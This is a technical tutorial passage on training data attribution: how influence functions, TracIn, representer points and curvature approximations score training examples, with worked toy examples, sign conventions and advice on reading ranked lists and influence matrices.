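# Visualising how training examples influence a neural network's predictions

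## What an influence picture shows and how to read its signs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. The training program runs the network on labelled examples and computes a loss for each output, a number that is high when the output is far from the label. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The trained network contains only the parameters, not the examples, but every prediction still depends on the examples that shaped them.

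Training data attribution methods trace a model's prediction back to its training examples. They give each example an influence score, which shows whether the example pushed the model towards or away from that prediction. An influence picture is any drawing of these scores, such as a ranked list or a map of a whole dataset.

A saliency map, the more familiar kind of explanatory picture, colours the words or pixels of the test input (the input whose prediction needs explaining) by how sensitive the output is to each. Bau Lab's *Salience Maps* describes this as finding direct input-to-output sensitivities. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, compare saliency maps with influence lists for text classifiers. In one test item, the model had to decide whether "The manager was encouraged by the secretary"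 implies "The secretary encouraged the manager", and it correctly answered yes. The saliency map coloured single words in the pair. The influence list showed training pairs, and in one of the top ones the second sentence repeated the first. A reader might suspect from this that the model relies on shared words, which is hard to see from the saliency map.

The two kinds of picture can disagree. Han and colleagues found that in sentiment classification, training examples containing the test sentence's most salient word tended to have higher influence, but the trend was reversed for sentence pairs like the one above. They used only 50 test examples for the first task and 30 for the second, so the size of the disagreement is uncertain.

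### The leave-one-out effect

The direct way to find out how a training example affected a model is to remove it and retrain. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) defines the leave-one-out effect as the loss on a test example after this retraining, minus the loss when the model is trained on everything. Both runs use the same settings and the same random starting parameters. A positive effect means the loss rose without the training example, so the example was helpful for that test example. A negative effect means the loss fell, so it was harmful.

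This requires retraining once for every training example, which is impractical for a large network. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated the effect without retraining, using gradients and the curvature of the loss. Most influence pictures today show similar estimates. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out that the true value also depends on the architecture, the rest of the training set and the random seed. The same example could therefore score differently in another training setup.

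### A matrix small enough to check by hand

A simple example is a model that predicts y = θx, a straight line through the origin whose slope θ is its only parameter. The training examples, written as (x, y), are A (1, 2), B (2, 2) and C (1, 0). If the loss is half the squared error, the best slope is θ = 1. That line runs exactly through B, passes 1 below A and passes 1 above C.

The test examples are T1 (1, 1.5) and T2 (1, 0.5). Both have x = 1, so the model predicts 1 for both, which is half a unit too low for T1 and half a unit too high for T2. An influence matrix has one row for each training example and one column for each test example. Here positive means helpful:

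| | T1 (1, 1.5) | T2 (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A (1, 2) | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| B (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| C (1, 0) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Retraining without A confirms the signs. The slope drops to 0.8, the loss on T1 rises from 0.125 to 0.245, and the loss on T2 falls from 0.125 to 0.045. Including A pulls the line up, which reduces the loss on T1 but increases it on T2. C pulls the line down. Whether A is a helpful training example therefore depends on the test example.

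The sizes are only approximate. The scores come from the influence-function formula, which gives a rate of change per unit of weight on a training example. Dividing a score by the number of training examples estimates the effect of removing that example. A score of 0.25 therefore gives an estimate of about 0.08, while the actual changes from removing A were 0.12 and −0.08.

B affects the fit even though its influence scores are zero. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, prove that for squared error and some other common losses, an example's influence has its training residual as a factor, which is the gap between the example's label and the model's output. The line fits B exactly, so B's residual and influence are both zero, and deleting only B leaves the slope at 1. But once B is gone, removing A changes the slope from 1 to 0, instead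 of to 0.8. Scores for single examples cannot show this. Hammoudeh and Lowd discuss it as group influence, the joint effect of removing several examples, which can be much larger than the sum of the separate effects. Duplicates are the clearest case, because deleting one of two copies may change nothing even if deleting both would change a great deal.

The subject also began with linear regression. R. Dennis Cook's 1977 paper *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* dealt with data points that have an outsized effect on a fitted model. Related ideas already existed, including influence functions, which Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, trace to Hampel's 1974 work. In ordinary regression, a formula gives the effect of deleting a point without refitting the model. Geertsema and Geertsema quote it from Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book. Deleting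 training point j lowers prediction i by h_ij r_j / (1 − h_jj), where r_j is the residual and h_ij measures how strongly prediction i responds to label j. For A in the toy model, this is (1/6) / (5/6) = 0.2, exactly the drop from 1 to 0.8. The early datasets were tiny; one from 1980 had 24 observations. Koh and Liang applied the method to neural networks in 2017, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested versions of it on language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

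### Columns, rows and blocks

Each column shows how much every training example influences one prediction. Sorting column T1 from highest to lowest gives A, B, C. A ranked list of influential examples contains only the two ends of a sorted column.

A row shows one training example's influence on many predictions. Rows with large entries nearly everywhere are common in practice, and they make it harder to explain one particular prediction. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) used a small image classifier and collected the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. These 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different images. The classifier fitted those images badly, giving their own labels an average probability of just 0.511. We would expect this from the residual factor, since a large error produces a large gradient.

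Sometimes a crowded row exposes a fault in the data. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dys-XAI*, trained a classifier to grade dysarthria, a motor speech impairment, from recordings. Many test recordings from the severe group shared nearly the same top training examples. The researchers listened to these training examples and found that several were almost silent. The classifier may have learned to associate near-silence with severe impairment.

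Each block shows the average influence score between a group of training examples and a group of test examples, grouped for example by label. Wu and colleagues grouped recordings by four grades of speech: typical, mild, moderate and severe. Typical test recordings got positive average influence only from typical training recordings, and the most negative average, −4,261, came from mild ones. Moderate test recordings got positive average influence from moderate (21,570), mild (5,400) and severe (2,031) training recordings. This suggests a sharp divide between typical and impaired speech, with more gradual differences among the impaired grades.

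The magnitudes are harder to interpret than the signs. Typical recordings supported each other with an average influence of 1,831, compared with 22,915 for mild recordings. Wu and colleagues suggest that typical speech is prototypical and needs less evidence. It seems at least as likely that the classifier fits typical recordings better, since well-fitted examples have small gradients. It got 93.7% of typical test recordings right and 5.5% of mild ones. Averages can also hide influences that cancel out. In the toy matrix, the block of A and C against T1 and T2 averages zero, though none of its entries is zero.

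Readers may want to check the axes before interpreting a figure. Wu et al. and Geertsema and Geertsema both put test examples in the rows and training examples in the columns.

### Clashing signs and names

Two papers can compute the same quantity for the same pair of examples and report it with opposite signs. Koh and Liang's formula gives the change in test loss when a training example gets slightly *more* weight. Extra weight on a helpful example lowers the loss, so helpful examples have negative values. Removing an example changes the loss in the opposite direction. Koh and Liang plot the negative of their formula, so helpful images have the highest values in their figures. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FASTIF*, keep the formula's sign and therefore call harmful examples "positively influential". Barshan and colleagues include the minus sign in the definition, so positive means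 helpful, as in the toy matrix.

The names for these examples also differ, and they aren't always interchangeable. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call examples that lower the test loss proponents and those that raise it opponents. They wanted neutral words because "helpful" sounds odd when the test example has the wrong label. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, call examples excitatory if they raise the network's score for a class and inhibitory if they lower it. Hammoudeh and Lowd use "proponent" and "excitatory" as synonyms, which works when the model's prediction is correct. Garima and colleagues note that the correspondence reverses when the model misclassifies the test example, because examples that push the model towards the predicted class then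 push it away from the true one.

| Work | Target quantity | A positive score means | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | loss on the test label | harmful in the formula, helpful in the plots | helpful / harmful |
| Guo and colleagues | loss on the test label | harmful | positively influential = harmful |
| Barshan and colleagues | loss on the test label | helpful | helpful / harmful |
| Garima and colleagues | loss on the test label | lowers the loss | proponent / opponent |
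| Yeh and colleagues | score for a class | raises that class's score | excitatory / inhibitory |
| Han and colleagues | loss on the predicted label | supports the prediction | supporting / opposing |

If a loss-based picture doesn't state its sign convention, a reader can find it by scoring a training example against itself. Under the usual formulas, giving an example more weight cannot raise its own loss, so its score for itself must be helpful, or zero if the model fits it exactly. A nonzero self-influence score therefore has the sign that the software uses for "helpful". In the toy model, A scores +0.5 on itself, so positive means helpful.

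### Why the target quantity matters

A flipped sign is easy to undo, but changing the target quantity (the output whose change the scores measure) changes what the scores mean. T1 and T2 have the same input, so the model makes the same prediction for both, but A's score changes sign between them only because their labels differ. If the scores measure the change in the prediction instead of the loss, A raises the prediction in both cases and C lowers it in both. A loss-based score combines a training example's effect on the prediction with whether that effect moved the prediction toward the true label.

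The distinction rarely matters for a correct classification, but ignoring it can reverse the explanation of a wrong one. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the training data. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of those misclassified children, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The one who had not been readmitted was strongly helpful and the other three were strongly harmful. The three harmful children explain the mistake, because they are the supporting examples, which pushed the model towards the output it gave. The helpful child is a conflicting example, which pushed against that output.

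With two classes, this reversal is exact. Raising the probability of one label lowers that of the other, so switching the loss from the true label to the wrong predicted one multiplies every score by the same negative number and reverses the ranking. With three or more classes, the reversal may not hold, because a training example can take probability away from a third class and lower the loss on both the true label and the predicted one. Such an example is both helpful and supporting.

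Guo and colleagues tested this with a simulator, a second model that learns to imitate the first model's predictions. They fine-tuned the simulator on influential training examples and checked whether it imitated better. Helpful examples improved the imitation when the first model had been right, and examples harmful to the true label improved it when the first model had been wrong. They plot only a handful of test cases, but the direction of the results matches the reasoning above. Han and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the loss on the label the model chose, so a positive score always means support for the model's actual output.

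The distinction also affects how to read Wu and colleagues' matrix, because their scores use the true label. The classifier got about 19 in 20 mild test recordings wrong, so the training recordings they call supportive mostly supported an answer the classifier did not give.

Language models often have no single true label, so the choice of target is more open. Anthropic, the AI company, describes starting from a measure of interest, such as the probability the model assigns to a given response. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) move further from the single test example. They measure how strongly a direction in the network's internal activations that stands for a trait such as "evil" responds. They fine-tuned a language model on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad material such as wrong medical advice, then removed the training examples with the highest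 scores and retrained. On all four datasets, filtering by the concept reduced the trait more than filtering by ordinary influence scores did, as rated by another language model.

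## How influence scores are computed

The scores in the toy matrix came from a formula that needs no retraining. Koh and Liang derive it by calculating what happens when one training example counts for slightly more or less, which is easier than calculating the effect of removing the example.

### The derivation

Training on n examples adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the average loss, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), in which each example zᵢ has a weight of 1/n. The derivation assumes that this loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with one lowest point, θ̂, and that training has reached it.

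Now give one example z some extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The lowest point moves a little, to θ̂ + Δ. The gradient at any lowest point is zero, so

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

For a small move, the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. Since θ̂ was the old lowest point, ∇R(θ̂) is zero. The second term is approximately ε∇L(z, θ̂), because ε and Δ are both small and their product is negligible. That leaves HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ̂), so

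Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, and multiplying by it is the matrix version of division. The last step is the chain rule. A parameter shift of Δ changes the test loss by about ∇L(z_test) · Δ, so each unit of extra weight on z changes the test loss by

−∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Removing z takes away its weight of 1/n, which means setting ε to −1/n. The two minus signs cancel, and the predicted rise in test loss is

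(1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Without the 1/n, this is the influence score, with positive values for helpful examples.

By the same reasoning, replacing a training example z with an altered version z′ shifts the parameters by about −(1/n) H⁻¹(∇L(z′) − ∇L(z)). The edit can be large, such as a different label, because the calculation moves weight gradually from z to z′.

### The toy model again

For half the squared error, an example's gradient is its prediction minus its label, times x. At θ = 1, the gradients are −1 for A, 0 for B, +1 for C and −0.5 for T1. The second derivative of each training loss is x², which is 1 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. H is the average of these, 2.

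A's score for T1 is therefore (−0.5)(−1)/2 = 0.25. Dividing by the three training examples gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.083.

| Example removed | Predicted slope | Slope after retraining | Predicted change in T1's loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.833 | 0.8 | +0.083 | +0.12 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.167 | 1.2 | −0.083 | −0.08 |

The prediction for C is nearly right partly by luck, because the formula makes two errors that almost cancel for C but add up for A. First, it uses the curvature from all three examples, but only two constrain the line after a removal, so the slope moves by 0.2 rather than the predicted 0.167. Correcting this would change the predictions to +0.1 for A and −0.1 for C. Second, the formula treats T1's loss as a straight line, but the loss is curved, which adds 0.02 whichever way the slope moves. Both errors matter less in a large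 dataset, where one example usually has little effect on the fit.

### What each factor does

A training example gets a large score if it has a large gradient, if its gradient lines up with the test example's gradient, and if the rest of the data does little to hold the parameters in place along that direction. Koh and Liang show what each part does by leaving parts out. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. With labels of +1 and −1, the score (positive for helpful) is

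y_test y · σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) · σ(−y θᵀx) · x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x.

Here σ(−y θᵀx) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label for the training image, so it is large when the model fits that image badly. Without this factor, many images that should have had almost no influence got high scores.

Without H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared helpful for a test 7, and every 1 appeared harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either, and only the labels determine the score's sign. Under the full formula, many of the harmful images were 7s. The model treated these 7s as very different from the test image, so training on them lowered its predicted probability that the test image was a 7.

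Koh and Liang say the inverse Hessian measures the "resistance" of the other training points. The toy model can't illustrate this because it has only one parameter, so H divides every score by the same number. Suppose instead that a model has two parameters, u and v, and that its training loss curves sharply along u (curvature 4) and barely along v (curvature 0.1). The test example has gradient (1, 1), training example P has gradient (1, 0), and training example Q has gradient (0, 0.2).

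Multiplying the gradients gives P a score of 1 and Q a score of 0.2. Dividing by the curvature changes these to 0.25 for P and 2 for Q. P can hardly move u because many other examples constrain it, while few constrain v, so even Q's weak pull has a large effect.

*Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the inverse curvature reduces the weight of directions in which a small parameter change would strongly alter the model's other predictions. The scores therefore favour examples that bear on one concept over examples that disturb the whole model.

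### Avoiding the inverse

The Hessian H of a model with p parameters has p² entries, so a network with only a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix. A standard method multiplies H by any vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, and repeating this multiplication is enough to approximate H⁻¹ times a vector.

The method first computes s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test), then takes the dot product of s with the loss gradient of each training example. This order saves work because the slow step, computing s, is needed only once per test example, however many training examples there are.

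There are two common ways to find s. Conjugate gradients searches for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. The minimum is at H⁻¹v, but every iteration has to go through the whole training set. The other method, LiSSA, starts with r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − αH̃) rⱼ₋₁,

where I is the identity matrix and H̃ is an estimate of the Hessian from a few randomly chosen examples. The constant α must be small enough to keep the values from growing out of control. After many repetitions, αr approaches H⁻¹v.

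In the toy model, with v = −0.5, α = 0.25 and the exact H = 2, the values of r are −0.5, −0.75, −0.875 and so on, approaching −1. Multiplying this limit by α gives −0.25, which equals v/H. A real network takes longer. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 iterations for 55,000 images of digits and averaged ten repeats.

### Damping

Neural networks break the assumptions of the derivation. Training often stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss can be flat in some directions or curve downwards in others. The calculation then divides by zero in the flat directions and reverses the sign of the contribution from those that curve downwards.

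The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + λI. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a small image network that had not converged after 500,000 iterations.

Damping can change which examples rank highest. With λ = 1, the two curvatures in the u and v example become 5 and 1.1. P then scores 0.20 and Q scores 0.18, so P again ranks above Q. As λ grows, the ranking approaches that of the plain gradient product.

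In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that this sensitivity is common in practice. In one case, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled a standard accuracy score. The best settings also varied between datasets and models, and checking them normally means retraining the model many times. The researchers propose a way to choose λ without retraining, but few published influence pictures show how a different λ would change them.

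*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) also replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, for large language models. G is computed as if the network's outputs changed linearly with its parameters near their current values. G has no negative eigenvalues, so G + λI has an inverse for any positive λ.

These changes alter what the score estimates. The damped version starts from the trained model and gives z slightly more weight, while penalising large changes to the parameters or to the outputs on the training data. The result is called the proximal Bregman response function. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, so a low score doesn't rule out that an example was important early on.

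### K-FAC and EK-FAC

G is as large as H, and LiSSA can need thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much compute as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead use K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an approximation of G that takes little compute to invert.

K-FAC first treats the layers of the network as unrelated, which splits G into one block per layer. The blocks are still too big. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries.

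The second simplification uses the fact that the gradient for the weight connecting an input to an output is the input's activation times the gradient at the output. K-FAC assumes that activations and output gradients are statistically independent. The block is then approximately A ⊗ S, where A contains the average products of pairs of activations, S contains the average products of pairs of output gradients, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so the example above requires inverting only two matrices with a million entries each, and the results can be reused for every later query.

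The independence assumption is often wrong. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) points out that K-FAC can't represent input patterns that produce both strong activations and large errors. K-FAC can therefore find useful directions but estimate the loss's curvature along them poorly. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions, which may still be wrong, but measures the curvature along each one from the average squared gradient.

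Hong and colleagues tested each simplification on small networks trained with 1,617 images of digits. Better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, and K-FAC's wrong curvatures accounted for most of the error. But Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from correcting these curvatures in language models, and used plain K-FAC. They also compressed the gradients, and their networks were much larger, so the two results may not conflict.

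With EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They included only the multilayer perceptron layers, not the attention layers, and searched only part of the training text. Computing the training gradients also required a lot of computation, which they reduced by handling dozens of queries together and by prefiltering the text for words similar to those in the queries.

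### TrackStar and stored gradients

A way to avoid recomputing the training gradients for each query is to store them, but a full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. TrackStar, the method that Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced, compresses them first. Each example gets the vector

g(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V),

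and the influence score is the cosine of the angle between g(z) and g(z_test).

The calculation first divides the gradient by the square root of V, the typical squared gradient of each parameter, which many training programs already track. This stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score. A random matrix, P, then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, or roughly one for every 120,000 parameters in the largest model tested, which has 8 billion.

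R is another curvature estimate, computed by averaging products of the compressed gradients' components. The method multiplies each example's compressed gradient by R^(-1/2), so the dot product of two examples' vectors includes the full R⁻¹ correction. Chang and colleagues first estimated R from training text alone, but many of the top results only resembled the question's template, such as "is located in the following country". They therefore mixed in an estimate from the test questions, which reduces the weight of what those questions share.

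The final step, taking the cosine, removes the effect of each vector's length. Without this step, searches often returned long, irrelevant passages, because a passage's gradient sums contributions from all its tokens. Chang and colleagues note that the step is equivalent to one of the corrections in Barshan and colleagues' *RelatIF*, which limits how much a selected example can change the overall loss. Taking the cosine also makes crowded rows less common.

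The cosine can rank short texts too highly. Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC with the same normalisation to look for the sources of facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, and 22% of the top ten results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute the fragments to the normalisation, because a single name makes up much of a very short text's gradient.

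The compressed gradients for 365 million web passages took up 87 terabytes. Their size also affects how much damping they need. Wang and colleagues found that methods with larger compressed gradients did badly with weak damping but did better once the damping was strong enough. This explains why keeping more information had previously seemed to make the scores worse.

### Gradient similarity and TracIn

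The simplest alternative leaves out the curvature and takes the dot product of the two gradients, ∇L(z_test) · ∇L(z). One more training step on z, with step size η, would change the parameters by −η∇L(z) and lower the test loss by about η times this gradient similarity. Some versions use the cosine of the angle between the gradients instead. In the u and v example, the cosine gives P and Q the same score, 0.71, because it ignores how small Q's gradient is.

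TracIn measures influence over the whole of training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracking Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), another version of the paper by Garima and colleagues, first defines the ideal influence of a training example z as the total reduction in test loss from all the training steps taken on z. If every step uses one example, the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss.

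Nobody can do this in practice without knowing the test example before training starts, and programs usually process examples in batches, with no obvious way to divide the fall in loss among them. TracIn therefore approximates each fall with a gradient product and uses only a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z_test) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z_test, θᵢ).

In the toy model, suppose training starts at θ = 0 and saves checkpoints there and at θ = 1, with a step size of 0.1. At θ = 0, the gradients are −2 for A, −4 for B, 0 for C and −1.5 for T1. At each checkpoint, each training example's gradient is multiplied by T1's gradient and the step size. Adding the products from both checkpoints gives 0.35 for A, 0.60 for B and −0.05 for C. B, whose influence function score was zero, now has the highest score because it contributed most to increasing θ from 0.

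Pruthi and colleagues argue that TracIn defines influence better when a dataset contains duplicate examples, because it gives credit to all of them. They also point out that it doesn't require training to have reached a minimum of the loss. The drawback is that TracIn records what happened in one training run, which doesn't determine what would have happened without a given example, because the model might have learned the same thing from the others.

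Influence scores also depend on which checkpoints are used. In an image classifier trained with some deliberately wrong labels, the 30th checkpoint was better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th emphasised trucks, probably because the network had learned these classes at different times. Late checkpoints often add little, because the loss has levelled off and the gradients are small. Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last one.

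The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Many networks use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients, so a large gradient doesn't always mean a large step. *OptiSelect* (2026) cites earlier work that adapted TracIn to Adam for choosing training data. For models trained with Adam, selecting data with the adapted scores consistently gave better data than selecting with the plain ones.

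### Representer points

Representer points divide up the prediction itself instead of estimating a change in loss. Yeh and colleagues consider only the last layer of a network, which multiplies a vector of features f by a weight matrix W to get a score for each class. If training includes a penalty λ‖W‖² on large weights and has reached a point where the gradient is zero, then

(1/n) Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂W + 2λW = 0.

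Solving for W shows that it is a weighted sum of the training examples' features. The scores for a test example with features f_t are therefore

Σ αᵢ (fᵢ · f_t), with αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂Lᵢ/∂(scoreᵢ).

Each term is one training example's contribution. The contribution is large when the training example has similar features to the test example and the model fits the training example badly.

The toy model needs a penalty for this to work. With λ = 0.25, the best slope is 0.8, so the prediction at x = 1 is 0.8. A contributes +0.80, B +0.53 and C −0.53, which add up to 0.8. The contributions are the same for T1 and T2 because the test label doesn't appear in the formula.

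For a network that is already trained, Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer with the penalty so that it reproduces the network's original outputs. This took less than a minute for an image classifier, and the outputs matched almost perfectly. But the method treats the features as fixed, so it can't show, for example, that a training image mattered because it helped train the earlier layers to detect fur.

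Negative contributions can still be informative. When a network labelled an antelope as a deer, many of the training images that most lowered the antelope score showed an antelope beside another animal and were labelled as the other animal.

The four methods give noticeably different scores for the same prediction:

| Method | A | B | C | What the score estimates for T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | how fast the loss would rise if the example lost weight and training found its new lowest point |
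| Gradient similarity | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | how fast the loss would fall if training took another step on the example |
| TracIn, two checkpoints | +0.35 | +0.60 | −0.05 | how much the loss fell when training used the example |
| Representer points, λ = 0.25 | +0.80 | +0.53 | −0.53 | how much of the predicted value comes from the example |

The sizes of the scores are not comparable between rows. A picture needs to be labelled with its method because the method affects how influential an example appears. B is irrelevant in the first two rows, the most helpful example in the third and a substantial contributor in the fourth. Other approaches include datamodels, which learn from many retrained models, and Bayesian influence functions, which average over many nearby parameter settings.

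### Software for language models

Two libraries from 2026 each put most of these methods into one program. One of them, *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), lets a user choose the curvature estimate, normalisation and compression separately. It can save the training gradients to disk for later searches, or process the training text once for a fixed set of queries and keep only the scores, which takes little storage and doesn't require compression.

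Bergson can also handle behaviour with no obvious correct answer. The user samples several responses to a prompt, and another language model grades how strongly each one shows the behaviour. Bergson combines the grades with the gradients of the responses to make the target quantity.

Quirke and colleagues recommend using whichever feasible method most closely follows the entire training run. MAGIC and SOURCE trace influence back through training, but developers of open models often publish only the final parameters. Users then have to rely on influence functions or gradient similarity for the original training data, though they can still use MAGIC and SOURCE to study their own fine-tuning.

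The second library, dattri-LLM, makes the gradient calculations faster without further approximation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, use the same fact as K-FAC, that a layer's gradient comes from its input activations and output gradients. The library can store these two parts and multiply gradients without ever building them. For two passages, the product is

Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ · a′ₛ)(gₜ · g′ₛ),

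where aₜ and gₜ are the activations and output gradients at token t of one passage, and a′ₛ and g′ₛ are those at token s of the other.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a passage of 512 tokens, the two parts contain 4.2 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full gradient. For passages longer than 2,048 tokens, the full gradient is smaller. The library estimates the resources each form needs for each layer and operation, and uses the form that needs less. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs.

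### Choosing a loss and combining tokens

Most work on influence scores has focused on estimating curvature more accurately or with less compute. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead studied which loss to use for computing the gradients and how to combine token scores into a document score.

Language models normally train with cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues replaced it, only for computing gradients, with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

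∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) ∇(negative log-odds).

If the model assigns a token 99% probability, the token's cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth the size of its log-odds gradient. A model that has learned a fact well assigns high probability to the words that state it, so with cross-entropy those words contribute almost nothing to the score. B's influence is zero in the toy model for the same reason.

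To test the change, the researchers fine-tuned language models on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. They also added distracting documents with the same wording as the test questions. In one of these models, gradient similarity found 1% of the right documents. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, changing only the loss raised it to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%. Changing the loss moved one document about a made-up rule from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12.

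These conditions were unusually favourable because the answers were single tokens and the distinctive names made the right documents easy to find with BM25, an ordinary text search. The best number of tokens also varied. In a test with real facts, choosing the top tokens made little difference, although changing the loss still helped. The model didn't train on the negative log-odds, so the new score is no longer the derivative from the start of this section, and its support comes from experiments like these.

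Another choice is whether to subtract the scores for a wrong answer. Sindlinger and colleagues computed each training sentence's influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and subtracted its influence on "The boy hurt herself". This cancels out the influence of any text that supports both sentences equally, such as one about boys getting hurt. The subtraction was essential for reflexive pronouns and for words like "anymore" that usually need a negative. For facts and the two other grammatical patterns they tested, the ranking was fairly similar without it. Subtraction also requires a suitable wrong sentence, which is easy to write for a grammar test but may not exist for an open-ended response.

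## Pictures of one prediction: ranked lists, histograms and scatter plots

Scoring every training example for one prediction can produce millions of numbers. A ranked list shows the examples with the highest and lowest scores. A histogram shows how all the scores are distributed, and a scatter plot compares each example's score with another property of that example.

### Ranked lists

A ranked list usually shows training examples as rows of images or text snippets. Its two ends contain supporting and conflicting examples, or helpful and harmful ones, depending on the target quantity. Some researchers instead rank by the absolute size of the influence, which mixes the two kinds.

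The cut-off also varies. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) shows eight examples from each end, while *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders* (Kong and Chaudhuri, 2021) analyses the highest and lowest 0.1% of scores. A short list doesn't show how close the next example came, even if the eighth score is 0.31 and the ninth is 0.30. Every list also has a top example, even if no single training example mattered much. Printing the scores helps, but a reader still needs the rest of the column to judge whether 0.31 is large.

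The two ends of a list may look similar. Kong and Chaudhuri trained variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images, on unlabelled handwritten digits. Just over 80% of the strongest proponents showed the same digit as the test image, but so did about 40% of the strongest opponents. The opponents of a 2 were often other 2s with a different thickness or style. Someone looking only at the images could easily mistake these opponents for supporting examples.

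Kong and Chaudhuri also checked whether training images ranked first in their own lists, as we would expect if the scores are sensible. At least 99% of the 128 digits they checked ranked first. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, only about 60% did, possibly because the network fitted the photographs poorly.

### Why the same outliers top many lists

Badly fitted training examples have large gradients, which increase the size of their influence scores for almost every prediction. Suppose a model has two parameters and its training loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so the influence score is the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient. Two test examples, S and T, have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1).

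| Training example | Gradient | Influence on S | Influence on T | Cosine with S | Cosine with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| J | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| K | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The outlier has the highest influence on both test examples, although J's gradient matches S exactly and K's matches T. Dividing each score by the length of the training gradient, which is 5 for the outlier, gives the cosines, which rank J first for S and K first for T.

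Barshan and colleagues saw the same thing in a network that predicts the language of a surname. For the Russian name Vasyukov, ordinary influence functions listed Tokovoi, Nasikan, Bakai and three other names. All six are Russian, but the network classified them as Japanese, so their loss was high. After normalisation, the list contained Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Tzarakov and three similar names.

Both lists make sense. Training on a Russian name that the network misclassifies as Japanese probably raises the Russian score of many names, including Vasyukov. But the second list is more useful to someone who wants to know what makes this particular name look Russian.

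### How RelatIF normalises the scores

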